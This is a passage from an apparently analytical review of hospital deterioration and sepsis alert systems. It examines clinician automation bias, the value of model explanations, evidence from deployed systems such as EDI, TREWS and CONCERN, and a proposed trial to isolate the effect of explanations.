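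A study of treatment advice found a similar result. In Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues' *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Each clinician saw some cases with no recommendation, some with a recommendation for the drug five experts had judged best, and some with a recommendation for a drug the experts had judged a poor choice. The recommendations came with various forms of explanation. According to Nagendran's group, the explanations did not stop the poor recommendations from misleading clinicians.

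Explanations look better in experiments where the advice is always right. One example is *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), which compared AI predictions with the Centor score, a points score for throat infections. Clinicians who saw how much each input contributed to the AI's prediction recommended a confirmatory test for 51% of the patients without strep, compared with 30% when clinicians used the Centor score. So they were more cautious, or less willing to rely on a correct negative result. Much of the difference came from the AI rather than the explanation, because the figure was 45% when clinicians saw the AI's prediction with only information about its accuracy, and the differences between the AI versions could have been chance.

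### How strong automation bias can be

Researchers have measured automation bias directly in doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

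| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced mammogram readers did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Reading mammograms is a different skill from judging whether a patient is deteriorating, and here too the readers had no patient to examine. A nurse can count the patient's breaths at the bedside, which gives her evidence that doesn't depend on the model.

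The radiologists also had reason to trust the system, because it was usually right. On wards, about 12 in 13 alerts are false, so staff are more likely to ignore a true alert than to follow a false one too readily. They have more reason to trust the model when it gives no alert. In the earlier example, only 20 of the 8,930 unflagged patients deteriorate, so the model is right about 99.8% of them. People learn to rely on the absence of an alert when it is right so often, and the Brisbane nurses had already seen colleagues do so. None of the experiments above included a patient whom the model had wrongly left unflagged.

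Explanations may even make automation bias worse. Haas and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists who saw heat maps made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw only the AI's output, but overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. Both can happen if the AI is usually right. Other imaging research has found little or no gain in accuracy from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% with a heat map, but the further gain was not significant.

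### Trust ratings and correct decisions

Clinicians' opinions of explanations have poorly predicted how they use them. In the Imperial group's experiment with 86 doctors, those who rated the explanations as more useful didn't follow the explained advice any more closely. In the simulated ward, physicians rated the explanations 3.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, but how useful they found each kind was unrelated to how often they looked at it, though with 19 participants the study could have detected only a strong relation.

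Trust in a whole system may be more informative. In Vienna, physicians who said they trusted the software more also gave its advice more weight (a correlation of 0.56), and their own sense of how much it had influenced them correlated more strongly with that weight (0.81). Such ratings can give researchers some idea of how much clinicians rely on a model, but not whether they rely on it when they should. A clinician who follows all advice could give the same trust rating as one who follows only good advice.

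Clinicians can also rate an explanation highly because it agrees with them. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that clinicians were generally positive about explanations as a safeguard. But for a significant group, explanations reinforced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs, much as Rahman found in interviews.

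One way to find out whether people use the content of an explanation is to give them a bad one. The Vienna experiment in effect did this, though not by design, because its charts were made up and it had no genuine explanations to compare them with. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a more deliberate test, on insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the inputs and their contributions, had experts check that the result didn't make sense by chance, and gave it to clinicians in ten cases without telling them it was shuffled. They then compared its effect on accuracy and confidence with that of the real explanations. If clinicians do as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the real ones isn't helping them.

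Nagendran's group describes an experiment in which people outside medicine followed advice more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. The participants may have taken the presence of reasons as a sign of quality. Deterioration models need the same test. Adding it to a survey like Brown's would take little work, since the software already computes the shares and a researcher would only have to shuffle them to produce poor explanations.

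### Testing explanations on true and false alerts

The argument for showing explanations to nurses depends on the explanations leading them to dismiss many more false alerts than true ones. To test this, an experiment must show both correct and incorrect advice, each with and without explanations. Few experiments have done this.

| Experiment | Task | Known wrong advice | Comparison without explanations | Did explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice? |
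|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Deterioration alerts | No | No | Not tested |
| Laxar and colleagues | Survival of ward patients | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Nagendran and colleagues (86 doctors) | Sepsis doses | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Festor and colleagues | Sepsis doses | Yes | No | Cannot tell |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Diagnosis with X-rays | Yes | Yes | No clear benefit |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Choice of antidepressant | Yes | Yes | No |

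The two experiments that could have shown a benefit didn't find a clear one, and neither used vital signs recorded over time. The experiments most similar to a deterioration alarm didn't include wrong advice. So the evidence that explanations don't protect clinicians from wrong advice is indirect, and there is hardly any evidence that they do.

The eye-tracking paper proposes a six-group design that combines safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. A study of ward alarms would use true and false alerts in place of safe and unsafe advice. Researchers could take these alerts from past patients with recorded outcomes, so they wouldn't need a panel to decide which were right. They would have to exclude, or treat with care, the patients who stayed well because somebody acted in time.

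The proportion of true alerts is harder to get right. If an experiment keeps the ward's ratio of one in 13, a nurse who judges 26 alerts sees only two true ones, so 100 nurses produce 200 judgements of true alerts. Suppose nurses dismiss 10% of true alerts without explanations and 15% with them. An experiment with 100 nurses in each group could easily fail to detect that difference, although on the ward it would mean that nurses dismissed alerts for four more of the 80 patients. If researchers make half the alerts true to save time, nurses will soon notice that the model is often right and will follow it more readily than they would at work.

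Any such experiment would also leave out the patient, since a nurse reading a record on a screen can't see whether the patient is comfortable and talking or grey and confused. If looking at the patient settles most cases, explanations will matter less on a ward than in a survey. They could matter more if they prompt the nurse to go and look.

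## Studies of warning systems used in hospitals

Researchers can count deaths in hospitals that use these systems, but not in survey experiments. A large study published in 2026 examined a system that alerts an emergency team directly, so nobody has to consider the model's reasons before the team sets out.

### Alerts that go straight to the response team

The Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) is a risk score that comes with Epic's patient record software. In the comparison of scores at seven hospital campuses, it ranked patients by risk slightly less accurately than NEWS did. A New Jersey hospital group, RWJBarnabas Health, nevertheless connected it to its rapid response teams, the critical care staff who go to deteriorating patients on ordinary wards. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced the results in July, when the study came out in the journal *NEJM AI*.

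The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record, and a score above 60 sends a notification to the team's phones. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the software sends nothing if the patient already has intensive or comfort care, or has set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. The group began piloting the score at its main hospital in 2023. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the pilot team first adjusted the score because it was oversensitive, then decided to alert the response team rather than the bedside nurse or the attending doctor.

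The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals and compared those treated after the rollout with those treated before it. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The reported 18% reduction is in the odds of death, adjusted for differences in risk between the two groups. Applied to the starting rate, it would lower the risk of death to about 19.8%, a 14% reduction.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the system's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in those years, and the announcement mentions no hospitals that went without the system over the same period. The team's visits alone also can't easily explain the size of the effect. Team calls rose from 25.3% of high-risk stays to 37.5%, or about 12 more per 100 patients, while the adjusted figures imply about three fewer deaths per 100. If the extra calls alone prevented those deaths,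 more than one in four of them saved a life. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications.

Whatever its true size, the gain didn't depend on a clinician first weighing an explanation. Epic's software can list the readings that raised a score, but the notification went out before clinicians looked at such a list or made a judgement. After the rollout, more than 60% of high-risk stays still had no team call, so staff or the suppression rules were presumably filtering out many notifications.

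An earlier study of the same score sent alerts to different staff. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covered 9,938 patients on four general medicine units at Stanford, where a high score prompted the nurse and physician to confer. It used a regression discontinuity design, comparing patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally ill, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response team call or intensive care or to have a cardiac arrest, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1 points.

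A combined outcome that included team calls fell at Stanford, while team calls rose in New Jersey, although both used the same score. Stanford counted a team call as a bad outcome, whereas New Jersey used it as the treatment. It matters a great deal who gets the alert and what they have agreed to do about it.

### What staff saw, and who received it

The table sets out the main systems by what they show. The years are those of publication.

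| System | What staff saw | Who received it | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDI, New Jersey (2026) | Score and colour band | Rapid response team | Same hospitals before the rollout | Odds of death 18% lower |
| EDI, Stanford (2024) | Alert above a threshold | Nurse and physician together | Patients just below the threshold | Escalations 10.4 points lower |
| CHARTwatch, Toronto (2024) | Risk group | Physicians and charge nurses | Earlier patients, and other wards | Deaths 26% lower than before, 21% lower allowing for other wards (uncertain) |
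| Sepsis Watch, Duke (2020) | Risk category | Response team nurse, who phones the doctor | None for deaths | No estimate for deaths |
| Advance Alert Monitor, Kaiser Permanente (2020) | Nothing on the ward | Remote nurses, who call the ward's team | Patients without the system | Deaths within 30 days 15.8%, against 20.4% |
| eCART, four US hospitals (2022) | Score and risk band | Nurses and physicians | Same months of the year before | Odds of death 40% lower |
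| TREWS, five US hospitals (2022) | Alert page with the signs behind it | Physicians and other prescribers | Alerts that staff did not confirm promptly | Deaths 3.3 points lower |
| COMPOSER, San Diego (2024) | Alert with the model's top reasons | Emergency nurses | Same departments before | Sepsis deaths 17% lower |
| Digital sepsis alert, London (2020) | Alert from fixed rules | Ward and emergency staff | Patients whose alerts stayed hidden | Odds of death 24% lower |
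| CONCERN, two US systems (2025) | Colour, with a trend on request | Nurses and prescribers | Wards assigned at random to usual care | Deaths 0.55%, against 0.95% |

Reported gains are about as large for systems that show little or nothing about their reasons as for systems that list them. This comparison can't show whether explanations make a difference, because the studies differ in almost everything else, including patients, outcomes, staffing and how well they were done. Some of the gains are much less certain than others.

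### How much of the gain belongs to the system

CHARTwatch runs on the general medicine wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Each hour it sorts patients into risk groups from their demographics, laboratory results and vital signs. According to *From compute to care*, an account of its installation, the system pages the medical team and the charge nurse about high-risk patients, shows a risk label in the software that doctors use for handovers, and emails charge nurses twice a day. The hospital's main reported result was a 26% lower risk of unexpected death (Unity Health Toronto, *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients*, 2024).

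Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) found that 2.1% of patients died unexpectedly before their wards had CHARTwatch, compared with 1.6% with the system. They also followed 8,470 admissions to heart, lung and kidney wards that had no alerts, where deaths fell a little too. After allowing for that fall, the estimated reduction was 21%, with a confidence interval running from a 50% reduction to a 24% increase. CHARTwatch may well have saved lives, but the results are also consistent with no effect.

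In the eCART trial, published in *Critical Care Medicine* in 2022, Christopher Winslow and colleagues hid the scores from staff for ten months, then showed them during the same ten months of the following year. Physicians were asked to consider intensive care for patients with high scores, and staff were asked to check vital signs every two hours for those with intermediate scores. Among the 6,681 patients with raised scores, deaths fell from 13.9% to 8.8%. But deaths also roughly halved, from 0.49% to 0.26%, among patients whose scores were too low to trigger either response. Perhaps staff became more watchful in general, or perhaps the hospitals had healthier patients or better care in the second year. In either case, the alerts can't account for the whole fall in deaths among patients with raised scores.

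A study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, followed 6,877 patients with sepsis. Those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, a relative reduction of 18.7% (reported in Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*). Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the study compares prompt responses with slow or absent ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Doctors may confirm an alert quickly because the patient's sepsis is obvious or because the department is quiet. Both could affect survival, and the adjustment covers only what the record contains.

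Kate Honeyford and colleagues (2020) studied a group of London hospitals that switched on a sepsis alert in phases, so the software calculated alerts for some patients without showing them to anyone. The odds of death were 24% lower when staff could see the alert. *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a later summary for the public funder NIHR, gives a smaller figure, a 14% relative reduction in deaths, and reports that flagged patients were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. The alert used fixed rules, so good results don't require machine learning. However, the hospitals didn't choose the order of the phases at random.

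Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* also compares patients whose alerts were sent to staff with patients whose alerts were generated but not sent. The study included 2,740 patients on four units in New York. Patients whose alerts were sent were more likely to get drugs to support the heart and circulation, and fewer of them died within 30 days. Again, patients weren't randomly assigned to the two groups.

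### The randomised evidence

CONCERN has the strongest design. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for a trial that would assign whole hospital units, rather than individual patients, to the system or to usual care. The results came out in 2025, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 units and about 60,000 admissions. Mortality was 0.55% on units with CONCERN and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, and stays were shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, as one would expect if staff were acting sooner.

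Whether an input is a shortcut depends partly on who reads the output. CONCERN predicts from charting that reflects nurses' own worry, which other clinicians may not know about. A physician covering several wards doesn't know that a nurse has checked one patient four times since midnight, and a yellow or red label passes on that nurse's concern. An auditor who removed every charting input from CONCERN would have removed the signal that the trial tested.

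The second randomised result is smaller. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies, including one in a Thai emergency department where 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% with standard care. Faster antibiotics could plausibly reduce deaths, but hospitals can also easily speed up antibiotics by treating more people who don't have sepsis.

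Results from older early warning scores are a reason for caution about newer systems. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, a 2026 overview of reviews, found at best small and inconsistent reductions in deaths, cardiac arrests and intensive care admissions from response systems built on these scores. The newer results look better, but many come from hospitals evaluating a system they had built or just spent years installing.

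### How staff respond to the alerts

Reported adoption varies widely. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians who used TREWS, reports that the system raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of all alerts, and did so within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, cites a health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023.

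The obvious reason is that TREWS alerts were right far more often. Part of that accuracy came from delaying alerts. At the hospital in the interview study, TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, as the staff had asked. Every alert therefore comes with a reason that a doctor recognises, such as a rising creatinine, but later than the model could have sent it. When an alert is easy to justify, a good doctor was often about to reach the same conclusion without it.

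Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), from the TREWS team, found that clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond to the next one. This supports the prediction by Rahman's interviewees that their trust would come from repeated use. But it may only mean that some clinicians respond to alerts and others don't.

Staff can respond to an alert without changing the patient's care. Jennifer Ginestra and colleagues (2019) surveyed staff at a Philadelphia hospital within six hours of each alert from a machine-learning sepsis system, over six weeks in 2016. Among those who answered, 30% of nurses but only 9% of providers (doctors and others who prescribe) said that the alert had changed the patient's care. Only 24% of nurses and 13% of providers identified a new clinical finding after the alert. The 9% figure is uncertain because it represents about ten people, as only 107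 providers replied, covering 30% of the 362 alerts. But the difference between the professions is consistent with CONCERN, since nurses and doctors start with different information about the same patient.

In a companion study of the same system, Heather Giannini and colleagues found that lactate testing and intravenous fluid use rose slightly after the alerts went live, with no significant change in deaths. Doctors who say an alert changed nothing may therefore be correct.

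*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that many trainee doctors at one academic health system find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of staff views, also describes complaints about false alarms and opaque algorithms. Staff valued an alert most when the patient's data were hard to read or when the alert came with a specific action.

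### Alert fatigue and limited staff

Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to stop reacting to alerts after too many useless ones. Hospitals mostly fight it by sending fewer alerts. The New Jersey system's six-hour rule is one example, and Duke silences its adult deterioration alert for the same interval, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. Silencing is crude, because staff need to hear again about a patient who gets much worse in the fifth hour. A better system would send another alert during the interval if a new reading raised the risk, which would require the sort of calculation that DeltaSHAP performs.

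Staff time also limits how many alerts are worth sending. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) uses records of 85,160 patient visits at eight New York hospitals that were considering Epic's sepsis score as a trigger. It argues that a threshold chosen from the predictions alone is not the best one when staff can see only a limited number of patients. If the threshold produces 25 alerts in a shift and a team can visit ten patients, the team has to choose which ten to visit.

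Explanations could help with that choice, but they take time to read. In the earlier example of 1,070 alerts, 990 of them false, a nurse who spends 30 seconds on each explanation would spend about nine hours reading. If a wasted bedside visit takes ten minutes, explanations save time overall once they prevent 54 of the 990 wasted visits, or about one in 18. This suggests that reading time is a weak argument against explanations. A much stronger one is the risk that they lead staff to skip some of the 80 useful visits.

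### Nurses who do the explaining

Duke University Hospital began using Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. Its deep learning model gives no reasons for its predictions. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that an earlier alert had worn out the frontline staff, so the team assigned rapid response nurses to monitor Sepsis Watch. A nurse watches a screen that sorts the department's patients by risk. When a patient is at high risk, the nurse phones the emergency doctor and then follows up on the treatment.

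Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied this work through ethnographic observation and interviews for *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 report from the research institute Data & Society. They found that the nurses did the explaining. Before phoning a doctor, nurses searched the patient's chart for what might justify the alert. They also had to judge when to call a busy doctor and how to discuss the alert without seeming to tell the doctor how to do the job. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the new system disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and somebody had to mend them. Little of this work appeared in the official workflow.

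*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a study based on interviews with staff about Sepsis Watch, lists the value of human communication and the nurses' own strategies among the factors that shaped how the system worked. It also describes the Sepsis Watch nurse as a new role with its own skills.

The nurse gives the doctor a justification, in the sense that Hatherley and colleagues use, and this is probably more useful than an attribution. The doctor can check and act on "His lactate is 3.1 and he's confused", though it may have nothing to do with why the model raised the alert. But almost anyone in an emergency department has some abnormal reading, so a nurse who searches a chart for reasons to believe an alert will usually find one. Neither Duke study measured how often the nurses talked a doctor into treating a false alert.

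At 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California, specially trained nurses also review each alert remotely before contacting the ward's response team, so ward staff never see the false alerts that these nurses reject. Kaiser Permanente tested the system in 2013 and rolled it out between 2016 and 2019. Patients with alerts had lower mortality and fewer intensive care admissions (17.7%, against 20.9%) than comparable patients without the system.

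In San Diego, emergency nurses received alerts from COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, and decided whether to tell the physician. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that they told the physician about roughly 55% of the alerts, and that those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. Each alert listed the top reasons for the prediction, so COMPOSER is one of the few systems in use that give an explanation to someone who only has to accept or reject the alert. The study would have been an ideal place to test the explanations by hiding them from half of the nurses. It compared the departments with their own past, so it can't show whether nurses were right to hold back the other 45% of alerts.

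### The Epic sepsis model after 2021

Epic's first sepsis model did more than any other to make hospitals suspicious of vendors' claims. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Azamfirei and colleagues report that it had an AUROC of 0.63, 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity, and that 12% of its alerts were correct. It flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. It identified only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

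The first version of Epic's model did even worse in the same hospital's 2024 test, though the second version has done much better. Explanations would not have made the first version useful, because even a nurse who understood every reason would have been choosing among alerts that were nearly always late or wrong. The Michigan team found these faults by validating the model, as Ghassemi recommends.

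### Which patients a complex model helps

A Danish study in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2026), with an earlier preprint titled *Complex models, marginal benefits*, gives reason to doubt that most wards need a learned model. The researchers compared how well NEWS and a boosted-tree model predicted death within 24 hours. The boosted-tree model also used laboratory results, age, sex and medical history. The final version covers 2,080,765 hospital encounters at 15 hospitals from 2018 to 2023. Yesil (2026) reported on the study in November 2026 in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*.

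The boosted trees had the better AUROC in the preprint, 0.932 against 0.902. The researchers' main measure was net benefit, which charges a model for its false alerts:

net benefit = (true alerts / patients) − (false alerts / patients) × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the risk at which staff would want an alert. If they would act on a 5% risk, they accept 19 false alerts for each true one, so each false alert subtracts 1/19 of the benefit of a true one. A gain of 1 per 10,000 is equivalent to correctly identifying one more patient in every 10,000, with no extra false alerts.

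| Patients | Gain of boosted trees over NEWS, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All | 1.9 at most |
| NEWS 0–4 | 0.9 |
| NEWS 7 or more | 78.1 |

Among the sickest patients, the model correctly identifies about one more death in every 128 patients, compared with about one in every 11,000 among those with low scores. The same study found that staff could drop blood pressure and temperature from NEWS for low-risk patients with almost no loss, but doing so for high-risk patients lost 60.2 identifications per 10,000.

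A NEWS of 7 already calls for an emergency review, so the complex model helps most with patients whom staff should be attending to anyway. It helps least with patients who look well, who were the best reason for having a model. But a team with six patients who need an emergency review has to decide whom to see first, and a better ranking could matter a lot. The study used past records and nobody acted on the predictions, so the 78.1 is a potential benefit and any lives saved would be fewer. Death within 24 hours is also a narrower outcome than deterioration, and a model might help more with patients who need intensive care and survive.

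If hospitals do aim these models at high-risk patients, the explanations have to change too. An attribution that compares a patient with a NEWS of 8 to an average ward patient will mostly list the abnormal vital signs that produced the score. A doctor choosing between six such patients needs to know why the model ranks one above the other five, so the reference input should be a typical patient with the same NEWS.

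### Separating the explanation from the rest

None of these studies can show what an explanation adds. In each, the hospital introduced the model, alerts, training and response rules together, and decided who would receive the alerts. All except TREWS then compared this whole package with its absence. Randomisation makes CONCERN's result more believable, but units received either the whole package, including the trend display, or none of it. TREWS cannot isolate the effect of an explanation either, because every clinician in the comparison could see the same page.

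Comparing systems with and without explanations also can't isolate the effect of the explanations. If deaths fall by 17% at a hospital whose system shows reasons and by 21% at one whose system shows only a label, the difference could come from the models, the patients' illnesses, the number of nurses at night or the before-and-after design. Even within one hospital, clinicians who open an explanation are probably more worried about the patient than those who don't.

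A trial that could isolate the effect would give every ward the same model, threshold, recipients and response rules, and change only the screen:

1. Some wards would get the alert alone.
2. Others would get the alert with the patient's latest readings and the time of each.
3. The rest would get those readings with the three that contributed most to the prediction marked.

The second group matters because a screen of recent readings may save a nurse from having to search the record, whether or not it reflects how the model made its prediction. Only the difference between the second and third groups measures the effect of the attribution. Researchers would have to randomise wards rather than individual alerts, because a nurse who had learned from explained alerts that the model relies on length of stay would also use that knowledge when responding to unexplained ones.

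Deaths would be the most important outcome and the hardest to use. If 18.6% of alerted patients die, as in New Jersey, then detecting a fall of one percentage point with the usual 80% power takes about 23,000 patients per group. Each of the three groups would need to be as large as the whole New Jersey study, before any allowance for differences between wards. A more practical measure is the share of patients who went on to deteriorate who were visited at the bedside within an hour of the alert. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 such patients per group, or about 19,000 alerts if one in 13 is true. This measure would slightly understate the benefit of a good explanation, because it would leave out patients who stayed well thanks to a quick visit. Researchers should also count visits to patients who never deteriorated, because an explanation that reduced those visits without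 delaying the others would be worth having even if deaths didn't change.

The trial would be cheap by medical standards, because hospitals redesign their alert screens anyway. Randomising the order in which wards get a new screen would add some work for the software team and a statistician, and wouldn't deprive any patient of an alert.
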